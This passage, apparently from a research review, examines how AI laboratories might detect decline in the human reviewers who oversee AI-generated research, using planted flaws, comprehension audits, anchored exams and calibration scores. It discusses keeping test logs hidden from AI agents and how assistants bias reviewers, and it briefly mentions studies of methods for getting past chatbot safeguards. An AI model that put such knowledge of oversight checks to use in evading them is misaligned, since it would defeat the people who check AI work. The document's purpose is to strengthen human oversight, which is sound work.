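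Scores can also move the threshold. Kunar and colleagues told some volunteers, falsely, that they were missing about 40 percent of the cancers in a set of mammograms and that most people missed 20 percent. These volunteers missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than volunteers who got no feedback, and their d′ was not significantly different. A reviewer who receives a poor monthly score might react the same way and pass the following month without having regained any skill.

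A laboratory therefore has to decide whether it is planting flaws to measure reviewers or to keep them alert. To keep them alert, it makes sense to plant flaws often and give immediate feedback, and Becker and colleagues recommend the feedback. To measure them, it would be better to plant few flaws and withhold individual results until the testing period ends. In either case, the score reflects how reviewers perform while flaws are being planted, and their detection of real flaws may drop if the laboratory stops.

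### Test scores and real screening for breast cancer

Mammography is one of the few fields where researchers can check test scores against real performance, because missed cancers often come to light later. British screening readers regularly take an announced test called PERFORMS, made up of difficult mammograms with known outcomes. In 2021, Yan Chen and colleagues reported a relationship between the cancers readers missed in this test and their performance in the national screening programme.

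The Australian study *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well with clinical audit* (Soh and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 radiologists' results on a test of 60 mammograms, a third of them with cancer, with two years of their clinical records. The share of cancers that a radiologist located in the test had a correlation of 0.57 with the share they detected in the clinic. This correlation accounts for about a third of the differences between radiologists, and with only 20 of them the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The radiologists' performance on healthy mammograms in the test was a poor guide to their false alarms in real work.

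An earlier Australian study by Soh and colleagues, *Screening mammography* (2013), had ten expert readers reread mammograms they had already reported on in the clinic. Their test readings agreed fairly well with the clinical ones, at 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is close to the 0.77 found when people read the same test set twice. But sensitivity appeared somewhat inflated under test conditions, as the low-prevalence effect would predict.

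Tests can also understate real performance. In an American study, *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) found that nine radiologists had judged mammograms better in the clinic than when they saw the same ones in an experiment. Perhaps they took less care when no patient depended on the answer. Because test results can be wrong in either direction, an employer can't apply a standard correction to estimate real performance from a test score.

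These results support using a well-made test to find out who is better at detecting flaws, but not to predict how many flaws will get through. To track decline, a laboratory would need to know that when one person's test score falls, their detection in real work falls too. That is plausible, but the correlation of 0.57 doesn't establish it, because it comes from comparing different radiologists at one time.

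### What hidden tests would require in an AI laboratory

Reviewers can consent to hidden tests by agreeing in advance that some of their work will be tests, without knowing which items. Chen and Howe told their participants about the false tumours beforehand, because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. The agreement should specify who will see the scores and what can happen to someone who does badly, because reviewers who fear for their jobs have a strong reason to flag everything. The laboratory would also need permission from the researchers whose names appear on the altered work, as Houston has from its police officers.

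A test would be harder to disguise in AI research review than it was in Houston. A reviewer can often ask the AI agent that did the research why it wrote a certain line, and the agent's records may show that it never wrote it. The laboratory would have to alter those records to match the line. The project's version history could also reveal the test. In Houston, one fingerprint examiner recognised a mock case because the custody record showed that the quality division had handled the item.

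Five people in Houston's quality division share this work, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that the programme has run without a substantial budget increase, but that smaller laboratories with no quality division would find it difficult to copy. A convincing flawed experiment, with code and data that agree, probably takes much longer to make than a mock blood sample.

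Every planted flaw needs a record. Houston logs the expected and reported results of each mock case, the analyst and the dates. Its early firearms records were incomplete, and some bullets lacked the invisible ink mark that showed which gun had fired them, or lost it during examination. As a result, 12 comparisons had no known answer. In AI research, a missing record would spoil the test and might also leave people believing a conclusion that the laboratory itself had made false. The log should contain the original version, the exact change, everyone who received the altered version and a date for withdrawing it. Neither the reviewers nor the AI agents that assist them should be able to read the log.

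The flaw also has to be removed before anyone builds on the result. Houston keeps its mock DNA profiles out of the national DNA database and its mock cartridge cases out of the national ballistics network. A false research result could spread within hours if another team cited it or an agent copied the altered code into a new experiment. It could also end up in the training data of the company's next model. To prevent this, the laboratory could put the altered work in a separate copy of the project that no other system reads from, and block a reviewer's approval from taking effect until someone has restored the correct version. At least one person with the authority to stop a release should know about every test in progress. To test reviewers who decide whether a model is safe to release, it would be wiser to disguise an old, finished project as a current one than to tamper with the evidence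 for a pending decision.

AI assistants create the most awkward problem, because they may flag the planted flaw for the reviewer. Where an automated checker reads everything first, a hit may therefore be weak evidence of the reviewer's own skill. The laboratory could insert the flaw after the automated check, or choose flaws that the checker is known to miss, but reviewers can still consult an assistant of their own. The laboratory should therefore log every assistant's output about the item and when the reviewer saw it, and count hits that followed an assistant's warning separately from hits the reviewer made alone.

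A misleading verdict from an assistant matters just as much. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of real firearms cases in which a second examiner checked the first one's conclusion. The odds that the two disagreed were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. The study could not establish who was right, but it suggests that a verdict can strongly sway the next person to look. If the assistant passes a flawed analysis and the reviewer agrees, the reviewer could have missed the flaw because of automation bias or lost skill, and it isn't always possible to tell which from the log. Turning the assistant off would distinguish the two, but reviewers would notice at once, and the test would no longer be hidden.

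## Examinations without AI help

An employer who announces the test can control the conditions under which reviewers take it. All reviewers judge the same material at a set time, without AI assistants and with enough time to think. People may try harder on an announced test, so the result shows what they can do rather than what they usually do. This suits a search for lost skill, because under these conditions haste, overload and automation bias are unlikely to explain a lower score.

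Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that requires an AI company's staff to demonstrate their understanding before work can continue. The nuclear power industry has had regular examinations for decades.

### Reactor operators

People who run the controls of an American nuclear reactor need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). To keep it, they must take regular tests and complete back-to-back training programmes of at most 24 months each (10 CFR 55.59, in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*). The NRC was planning to revise its rules for operators in 2026 (NRC, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026), but the August text of the regulation still contained these tests.

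The agency's guide for inspectors, NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), gives the details.

| Part of the examination | How often | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|
| Written paper | Once per 24-month programme | 30 questions |
| Job tasks | Every year | Five tasks, at least two of which contain a fault that forces the operator off the usual path |
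| Simulator scenarios | Every year | Two scenarios, each with five malfunctions and one major disturbance |

The NRC's *Principles and Practices for Licensed Operator Requalification Examinations* recommends 30 to 40 written questions, because scores on a shorter exam depend too much on luck. At least half the questions should test understanding and application, and none should be answerable just by looking something up.

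The tests focus on emergencies because ordinary shifts reveal little about how an operator would handle one. Similarly, reviewers' daily work alongside a good automated checker reveals little about how well they would review without it.

An operator who fails any part gets more training and then a second examination, normally as demanding as the first and with no question repeated exactly. The NRC can require proof of the training before the operator returns to licensed duties. If more than 20 percent of a plant's operators or crews fail, inspectors record a deficiency against the plant. A failure rate above 40 percent leads to an extra inspection, and at 50 percent the NRC may investigate the plant's whole training system. NRC's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) says the 20 and 40 percent thresholds are based on expert judgement.

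The plants write and grade these examinations. Until March 1994, operators also had to pass one that the NRC ran (NRC, *Information Notice No. 95-24*, 1995). The agency now checks how the plants conduct their examinations. Every two years, at least two inspectors watch part of an operating test and compare their pass-or-fail judgments with the plant's. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant's examinations, it can hold its own.

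An operator can get worse and still pass. If the pass mark were 80 percent, an operator whose score dropped from 95 to 82 would pass both times. Plants must keep the answers and results until the licence is due for renewal, normally after six years, so they could check for such declines.

The pass mark also needs a margin above the minimum skill required, because reviewers' skill has to last until the next test and until any retraining takes effect. In an example by Gan and Gan, people lose 10 percent of their capability per period and new training takes four periods to take effect. Someone who must never fall below a capability of 1 has to start at 1.37, which is 1 divided by 0.9³.

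### The least a reviewer needs to understand

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the least that a person in a particular job must understand to oversee work done with AI. It has three parts, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, so an examiner should score them separately. Here is what each part could involve for the earlier example of a report on a chatbot's new filter.

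| Ability | What a reviewer of the report might have to do |
|---|---|
| Verification: finding errors behind a plausible surface | Notice that some test requests also appear in the training data |
| Reconstruction: rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure | Work out from the raw files how the team calculated the failure rate, without an AI summary |
| Boundary awareness: knowing when to stop and call for help | Refuse to approve the report because the logs from two training runs are missing |

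Lin and colleagues want periodic checks without AI help. For software engineers, they suggest diagnosing planted bugs, explaining which conditions a program must always satisfy, and tracing the causes of a past incident. Doctors could review patient charts that contain planted errors. The checks need not cover everything the job once required, since an engineer who has forgotten a programming language's exact syntax may still be able to tell that a design is wrong.

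If people fail the examination, Lin and colleagues recommend that the employer have them do more of the reasoning when they work with AI, narrow their role (for instance by adding a second reviewer), or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. They object to holding people accountable for work that their job no longer lets them understand.

Lin and colleagues propose no numerical threshold and did not test the checks on anyone. They argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below a critical level, but the evidence for this is thin. Reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, for example, got worse by only a few hundredths of a point a year. Lin and colleagues also describe how AI help hides a lack of understanding until something unusual happens, which would make even a gradual loss look sudden to the people who discover it. If the loss is gradual,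 a laboratory has to choose its pass mark by deciding how many missed flaws it will tolerate.

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check this. An auditor can use a checklist, confirming for instance that the overseer has had training and knows about automation bias. Or researchers can run an experiment in which they watch overseers at work and record whether the overseers notice bad outputs. The checklist takes less time and expertise than the experiment but may miss people who can't do the job. Langer and colleagues found no agreed standard for either method, and no rule for how often to repeat the test.

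### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors. If they can't, the company would stop developing it and hold back any release that depends on it.

The auditors select a "contribution", a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as running an experiment and drawing a conclusion, or adding a new dataset. It may include hundreds of code changes and AI agent runs. Auditors choose some contributions because they are important or because there is a warning sign, such as a drop in review comments. They choose others at random to get a fair estimate of how common the problem is.

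Suppose a share f of all contributions would fail an audit. One random audit then has a probability of 1 − f of finding nothing wrong, and n independent audits all find nothing wrong with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits all come back clean with probability 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8 percent, and the chance of at least one failure is just over 99 percent. With 16 audits it is a hair under 99 percent. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers of audits:

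| Share that would fail | For a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Finding one failure is weak evidence of how common failures are. If only 10 percent of contributions would fail, 17 audits have an 83 percent chance of finding at least one. If 17 audits find no failures, the 95 percent upper limit on the true share is still about 16 percent. The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, the 99 percent chance of finding at least one drops to 90 percent.

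The audit resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The auditors first study the code, records and results without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, limited to perhaps 90 minutes, and ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or to answer. At least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work.

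How much they must know depends on the subject.

| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the software behaves, how the team did the work and why |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model, root causes of its behaviour |

The last row is there because nobody in the industry fully understands why large AI models behave as they do.

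The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A team can get a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing the gap, if the gap is in a less important area or was left by a colleague who has quit. A single critical gap means failure. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors have verified that the team has fixed the problem. The pause continues during an appeal. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold as though it had failed. Individuals face no discipline for a failure, which should make them less likely to bluff.

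No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits without binding pauses. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the laboratory staff's time. Two auditors would grade each audit separately, with the goal of agreeing at least 90 percent of the time. If the pilot finds no gaps in the staff's understanding, there may be none, or the audit may have missed them. A laboratory could test the audit by including a few volunteers who had no part in a project and had spent a day reading AI summaries of it. If the auditors can't tell them from the real team, passing the audit is little evidence that the staff understand their work.

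### One's own project and other people's errors

A comprehension audit tests whether people understand a project they were responsible for, but reviewers often have to find flaws in work they have never seen. Someone can be good at one and bad at the other. An engineer may know every line of an experiment's code and still not realise that the experiment lacks a control. Another may find a missing control in a stranger's report within minutes, yet fail an audit because an AI agent wrote the code for their own project and they never read it. The second engineer's problem is attention or workload, which retraining wouldn't fix.

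The grading rules make the audit an even poorer measure of evaluative skill. They require deep understanding of the design and software but only familiarity with the findings and analysis. Errors of scientific judgement do not count as failures of comprehension, though auditors should mention them in their recommendations. A team could therefore explain its work fluently, draw the wrong conclusion from it and pass. That is reasonable for an audit meant to ensure that somebody understands the work.

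In the main audit, one knowledgeable colleague can answer for everybody. Auditors could fix this by adding a second part to the meeting, in which each person has an hour to review an unfamiliar report unaided and is scored individually. The report may contain a planted flaw.

### Cramming, and examiners who lose skill

Short notice makes it harder to study for an audit, and follow-up questions can expose rehearsed answers. The auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it, such as notes from the time. Without such notes, they depend on team members' memories of what they knew months earlier, and even honest people can misremember.

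Cramming is a smaller problem when the test uses unfamiliar work, since nobody can study a report they haven't seen. But reviewers can still memorise a list of common flaws the night before, which will raise their scores above their usual level. A laboratory could pick a few people each month and give them a day's notice, instead of examining everyone in the same week. It could also let half of them revise for two days first. If revision brings people back to their old scores, an occasional refresher may be all they need.

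The examiners may lose skill too. In the proposed pilot, auditors would work on audits five days a week, which leaves no time for their own research. They may also use AI to prepare, as long as they can justify their opinions themselves. Bodkin and colleagues would rotate auditors between teams, compare their grading and have a review board watch for overreliance on AI. But comparing two auditors' grades won't reveal a problem if both have become lenient.

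Bodkin and colleagues want companies to keep recordings, transcripts or minutes of each meeting, mainly for appeals. A laboratory with recordings could also use them to check its auditors, by mixing a few from earlier years in with the new ones and having current auditors grade them without seeing the original grades. If an audit that failed in 2026 passes in 2029, either the standard has dropped or the auditors no longer notice the gap. The nuclear inspectors provide a similar check when they grade alongside the plant's examiners, as long as the inspectors have kept their own skill.

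### Comparing scores when the research changes

AI research changes within months, whereas reactor operators work with the same plant for years. An examination on how laboratories trained models in 2024 would soon be out of date, so examiners need new items. These may be easier or harder than the old ones, as probably happened with the *BMJ*'s test papers.

The usual way to tell whether reviewers have got worse or the examination has got harder is to repeat some items, called anchor items, from one examination to the next. If scores fall on the new items but not on the anchors, the new items are probably harder. If scores fall on both, the reviewers have probably got worse.

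Item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers use, turns this comparison into numbers by estimating each person's skill and each item's difficulty together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

P is the probability that a person gets an item right, θ (theta) is the person's skill and b is the item's difficulty. Skill and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the person has a 50 percent chance of getting the item right. A person with a skill of 1 gets 73 percent of items of difficulty 0 right, and 27 percent of items of difficulty 2. The difference between skill and difficulty can also be calculated from P: θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P)).

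Suppose a group of equally skilled reviewers takes an examination in two successive years. Half the items are anchors, all with a difficulty of 0, and the other half are new each year.

| | Anchors right | New items right | Overall score | Skill (θ) | Difficulty of new items (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 73% | 62% | 67.5% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second year | 62% | 73% | 67.5% | 0.5 | −0.5 |

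The overall score is the same in both years, but we can calculate from the anchor items that skill fell from 1.0 to 0.5. The new items in the second year must have been easy enough to hide the drop. In practice, people and items all differ, so a computer searches for the skills and difficulties that best fit all the answers.

Comparing the two years' results requires anchors, because the answers depend only on the difference between a reviewer's skill (θ) and an item's difficulty (b). If every reviewer lost half a point of skill, the results would look the same as if every item had become half a point harder. Some researchers who still do experiments by hand can also connect the two years by taking both examinations, but only if their own skill has stayed the same.

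The model requires many answers. If 30 reviewers attempt an item and half get it right, the margin of error on its difficulty is about ±0.7, which is larger than the entire loss in the example. Averaging over 20 or more anchors reduces this error.

The scores also shouldn't depend on how readily a reviewer reports flaws. One solution is to show the reviewer two different reports, exactly one of which is flawed, and ask which one it is, so that being more suspicious doesn't improve the score. Asking the reviewer to identify the flaw as well shows whether the choice was a lucky guess.

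### Leaked and outdated items

Anchors work only if people haven't learned the answers, but each time an examiner reuses an item, more people see it. Suppose the anchors in the example above had leaked, so that reviewers still got 73 percent of them right in the second year despite their loss of skill. The model would again put their skill at 1.0 and would put the difficulty of the new items at 0, so the results would show no decline.

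Nuclear plants face this problem every year, because their crews take the examinations in different weeks. Inspectors expect fewer than half of the items to repeat ones that earlier groups had in the same cycle. Plants must keep people who have finished a test item apart from those still waiting for it, and must give different items to anyone who helped write an examination. When one plant repeated too many questions, it and the inspectors compared scores on the repeated parts with scores on examinations without overlap. The scores were similar, so they concluded that the repetition had made no difference.

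An AI laboratory can also compare scores on the anchors with scores on the new items. If the anchor scores stay steady while the new-item scores fall, the anchors may have leaked, although harder new items would produce the same pattern. A better check is to write a variant of each anchor, with the same kind of flaw in a different report, and see whether people do much worse on it. The NRC similarly requires a question reused in a repeat examination to have at least one changed condition and one changed answer choice.

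If each half of the group gets a different set of anchors and the halves later swap sets, no one sees the same anchor twice, though colleagues can still discuss them. As with the log of planted flaws, the company's AI agents should not have access to the exam items and answers, because they could reveal them in an ordinary conversation.

Anchors can become outdated even if nobody leaks them. Reviewers may fail an item about a software library that the laboratory dropped two years ago because they have forgotten how the library worked. Other items get easier because the flaw they contain has become well known. A single outdated item is fairly easy to spot. If 19 anchors seem half a point harder than last year and the twentieth seems two points harder, the twentieth is probably outdated. If all the anchors become harder at the same rate, the model's estimates of reviewers' skill will fall even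 if their skill hasn't changed. Giving the same anchors to researchers who still work by hand can reveal this error, since their scores should fall as well.

The laboratory should write down its rule for removing items before it sees the scores. Otherwise a manager who dislikes the result could remove the most embarrassing items by calling them outdated. The laboratory can then replace perhaps a fifth of the anchor items each year, so that successive examinations still share most of them. Small errors in linking each examination to the next accumulate over the years. If each link adds an independent error of 0.15 to the estimate of skill, the error after four links is 0.3, so a comparison between the first and fifth examinations is only half as precise as one between neighbouring years.

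## Whether reviewers know how often they are right

Reviewers who have lost skill do less damage if they know it, because they can ask for help with work they can no longer judge. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A laboratory can test reviewers' calibration with questions whose answers it knows but withholds. For example, it might describe a finished experiment and ask whether the new method beat the old one, or hand over a report and ask whether another team repeated the result. The reviewer answers without AI help and states the probability that the answer is right.

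### The Brier score

The usual score for such answers is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) defines it as the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

N is the number of questions, p is the probability the reviewer gave, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a reviewer who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

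Suppose a reviewer always reports 90 percent confidence and is right nine times in ten. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is 0.09. If the reviewer is later right only six times in ten, the new score depends on whether they have noticed and lowered their stated confidence.

| | Right | Stated probability | Calculation | Brier score |
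|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Later, has not noticed | 6 of 10 | 90% | 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Later, has noticed | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 | 0.24 |

The loss of skill is the same in both later cases. But if the laboratory sends every verdict with a stated confidence below 75 percent to a second reviewer, it will send all the verdicts of the reviewer who has noticed the loss and none from the one who hasn't.

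When a reviewer gives each answer in a set the same probability p of being right, and a share q of them are right, the Brier score equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses this form for AI forecasts. The first term depends only on how often the reviewer is right, and the second is a penalty for misjudging how often that is. The score of 0.33 is therefore the sum of 0.24 from the first term and 0.09 from the second.

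The penalty disappears only when p equals q, so reviewers get their best expected score by stating what they believe. This incentive works only if nothing else depends on the answer. If managers treat "60 percent" as a sign of weakness, reviewers will learn to say 90 percent when they believe 60.

### Good calibration with less skill

A reviewer can stay perfectly calibrated while getting worse at telling flawed work from sound work. Suppose a reviewer flags 80 of 100 flawed analyses and 10 of 100 sound ones. Of the 90 analyses they flag, 80 are flawed, or 89 percent. Of the 110 they pass, 20 are flawed, or 18 percent. The reviewer is perfectly calibrated if they give each flagged analysis an 89 percent chance of being flawed and each passed analysis an 18 percent chance.

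| | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | d′ | Probability stated for flagged items | Probability stated for passed items | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.1 | 89% | 18% | 0.13 |
| Less skilled, still calibrated | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.5 | 86% | 31% | 0.18 |
| Equally skilled, overconfident | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2.1 | 99% | 1% | 0.15 |

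A laboratory needs to report d′ and calibration separately, because calibration alone would not reveal the loss of skill and d′ alone would not reveal the overconfidence. The Brier score gets worse in either case, so it can't show which has happened.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) trained language models to judge scientific hypotheses and tested them on fields left out of the training. Their calibration carried over to the new fields, but their ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. Similarly, a reviewer who moves to an unfamiliar kind of research and becomes appropriately less sure could stay calibrated while getting worse at telling true claims from false ones.

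Brier scores are also comparable only between tests with the same share of flawed items. If one item in ten is flawed, a reviewer with no skill can give every item a 10 percent chance of being flawed and score 0.09, the same as the good score in the first example.

### Experts predicting the results of AI experiments

Two studies have asked people to predict results in AI research, but neither reports how well calibrated they were.

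In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers who work on language AI to compare 45 pairs of competing ideas, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. Five researchers with relevant experience judged which idea in each pair had done better on a set of standard tests, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss.

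Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0 percent. But Wen and colleagues picked the best researchers using the same answers that produced this figure, so luck inflates it. Topics had an average of nine pairs each, and if five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69 percent right on average. So the 60 percent is no evidence that anyone had skill at this task.

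People did better in Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. Given background evidence on 100 advances in AI, participants correctly answered 73.0 percent of yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen. They picked the method behind it 67.0 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. All the events had already happened. Participants were told to skip any they recognised, but Wu and colleagues concede that some familiarity may have remained.

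If reviewers already do no better than chance on a set of test questions, their scores have no room to fall, so questions like those of Wen and colleagues would be useless for tracking a decline. Questions that people get right about three quarters of the time leave room for a drop.

### Does more confidence mean more accuracy?

Studies outside AI research have measured how sure people were, with very different results. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), experts predicted which of two versions of a product would win in a trial with real users. They were right 48.5 percent of the time overall and 49.3 percent when they were highly confident. If "highly confident" meant 90 percent, those answers would have a Brier score of about 0.42 (lower is better), far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50 percent each time.

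The social-science experts in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. On a five-point scale, their confidence averaged 3.58 when their ratings were correct and 3.46 when they were wrong, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Natural scientists were far better at telling when they were likely to be right in Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), *SciPredict*. Experts in physics, chemistry and biology predicted the results of recent experiments in their own subfields and were right only about 20 percent of the time. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable. *Large language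 models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) also found that experts were more often right when they were confident.

Sehwag and colleagues call this strong calibration, but a rating from 1 to 5 isn't a probability, so their results can't be used to calculate a Brier score. AI models were also more accurate on the questions that the human experts had rated as predictable, so the experts may have been good at recognising easy questions, which is not quite the same as knowing the limits of their own skill. That ability would still help a reviewer decide when to ask for a second opinion.

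A laboratory would have to test its reviewers on its own kind of research, because it can't assume that they resemble the natural scientists more than the product experts.

### Finding suitable questions

One possible source is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results, compared with 24 human experts. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An AI agent wrote and ran their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

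The tasks and expert scores are of little use for a calibration test. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models can't train on them. The human baseline is the best of at least two attempts at each task, which overstates what a typical expert can do. It also measures how quickly someone improves a result through experiments, and a person could be good at that but poor at finding flaws in a finished report.

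*TasteVal* includes a test of predicting results, but only AI models took it. Each model read the description of an experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same project and their scores, and predicted the new score. The test had 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks.

A laboratory could give its reviewers the same kind of test using its own unpublished experiments. Reviewers could predict whether each new experiment beat the previous best, a yes-or-no question that suits the Brier score. Some experiments give different results from run to run, so Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much of the prediction error was unavoidable. A laboratory should also repeat its experiments and drop any question whose answer changes between runs.

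Public results offer many more questions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of AI research ideas with known results from 724 public leaderboards. But reviewers may remember some winners, and the pairs may be as hard to predict as Wen and colleagues' pairs.

Predicting an experiment's result is also different from reviewing it. A reviewer who can't guess whether a new filter will work may still notice that its test data leaked into the training set. A test closer to reviewing would show the reviewer the full report and ask how likely a careful repeat is to confirm the conclusion. Tests with planted flaws can also measure calibration if reviewers state a probability with each verdict.

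### Self-assessment when AI helps

People who work with AI often overestimate how well they have done. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used an AI model to answer reasoning questions from the American law-school entrance test. They scored about three points above a comparison group's norm but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Because they were judging work done with AI, the result doesn't show whether they would also misjudge their unaided skill.

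Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise arithmetic with fractions and then tested them unaided. Most practised with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request, and some of these also got feedback on how much they were relying on it and what that meant for their learning. The feedback appears to have improved their scores on the unaided test, but it made no significant difference to how well they predicted those scores or how closely their confidence tracked whether their answers were right.

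Maier and colleagues also cite an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to ChatGPT. The students did worse in a later exam without it and didn't realise this. They were learners, like the participants in most such studies, and experienced reviewers may judge their own ability better. In another study that Maier and colleagues mention, paying people to assess themselves accurately did not make their assessments more accurate.

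### A three-wave study of problem-solving

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times in about six months. Each time, participants solved four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, with ChatGPT if they wished. Those who used it said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

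Accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on the easiest problem to 47.8 percent on the hardest. On the hardest, the share of people who believed their solution was correct exceeded the share of correct answers by 34.6 percentage points. Fewer people said they could prove their solution than believed it, by 13.8 points, so some trusted answers they said they could not prove.

The study is weak evidence about change over time. It had 21 participants in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third. Some people dropped out and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43 to 61 percent. Hümmer and colleagues report that confidence in proving answers declined, but the participants had changed too. The fall in accuracy is from easy to hard problems, not from earlier to later waves.

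The gap between belief and accuracy is uncertain because only people who had used ChatGPT answered the questions about belief and proof, whereas the accuracy figures cover everyone who submitted a solution. Hümmer and colleagues also did not test anyone's ability to check an answer. They suggest that future studies give participants AI solutions with planted errors.

### Effort that people don't notice

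How hard a task feels is no better a guide. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) had 20 computer-science students read six pieces of code, three with an AI assistant and three without. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed every few seconds, and the student pressed a button in response. People react more slowly when their minds are busier, so the delay gives a running measure of mental workload.

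Students reacted 11.2 percent more slowly in the AI condition, and still 6.9 percent more slowly during a quiz afterwards, when they no longer had the assistant. They did not rate the work as significantly more demanding, but a study of 20 people could miss a small difference.

The experiment measured workload during a single session, so it can't show whether anyone lost skill. The average quiz score was 3.2 out of 4 in both conditions, and students got full marks on about half of the tasks, so harder questions might have revealed a difference in understanding. About a quarter of the students read the AI's explanations instead of the code. A reviewer who does that every day could sincerely report that reviewing feels the same as before.

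### What Anthropic's staff say about their skills

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Some feared losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code, or becoming less able to supervise Claude. One said that with output so easy to produce, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something".

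These worries come from the interviews. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, has 24 questions on topics such as how often people use Claude and how much more they get done. None covers whether their skills have faded, so there is no figure for how many staff think they have, and nobody took a test of ability. A future survey could add the question, but it should be anonymous. The first item on this one is the respondent's name, and few reviewers would want to admit under their own name that they can no longer do their job.

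Staff who worry about losing their skill may be the ones who still practise and notice when they struggle, while those who have lost the most may feel fine. Anthropic cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped up their work.

A laboratory could find out whether its reviewers notice a decline in their skill by asking them to predict their score before each unaided examination. If their scores fall from one year to the next but their predictions don't, the reviewers have not noticed the decline. If both fall, the reviewers' own doubts could serve as an early warning between examinations.

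## Disagreement with independent experts

Planted flaws and finished experiments can't test judgments about which projects are worth doing, and hindsight may not either. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked up 414 papers that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted seven years earlier, and found no correlation between the reviewers' scores and the papers' citation counts. Citations measure influence rather than merit, and a proposal that nobody pursued has no citations.

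The only way to check judgments like these is to compare them with those of other experts. An employer can check whether a reviewer disagrees with independent experts more than before, but first has to know how much competent experts disagree with each other.

### How often safety researchers agree about proposals

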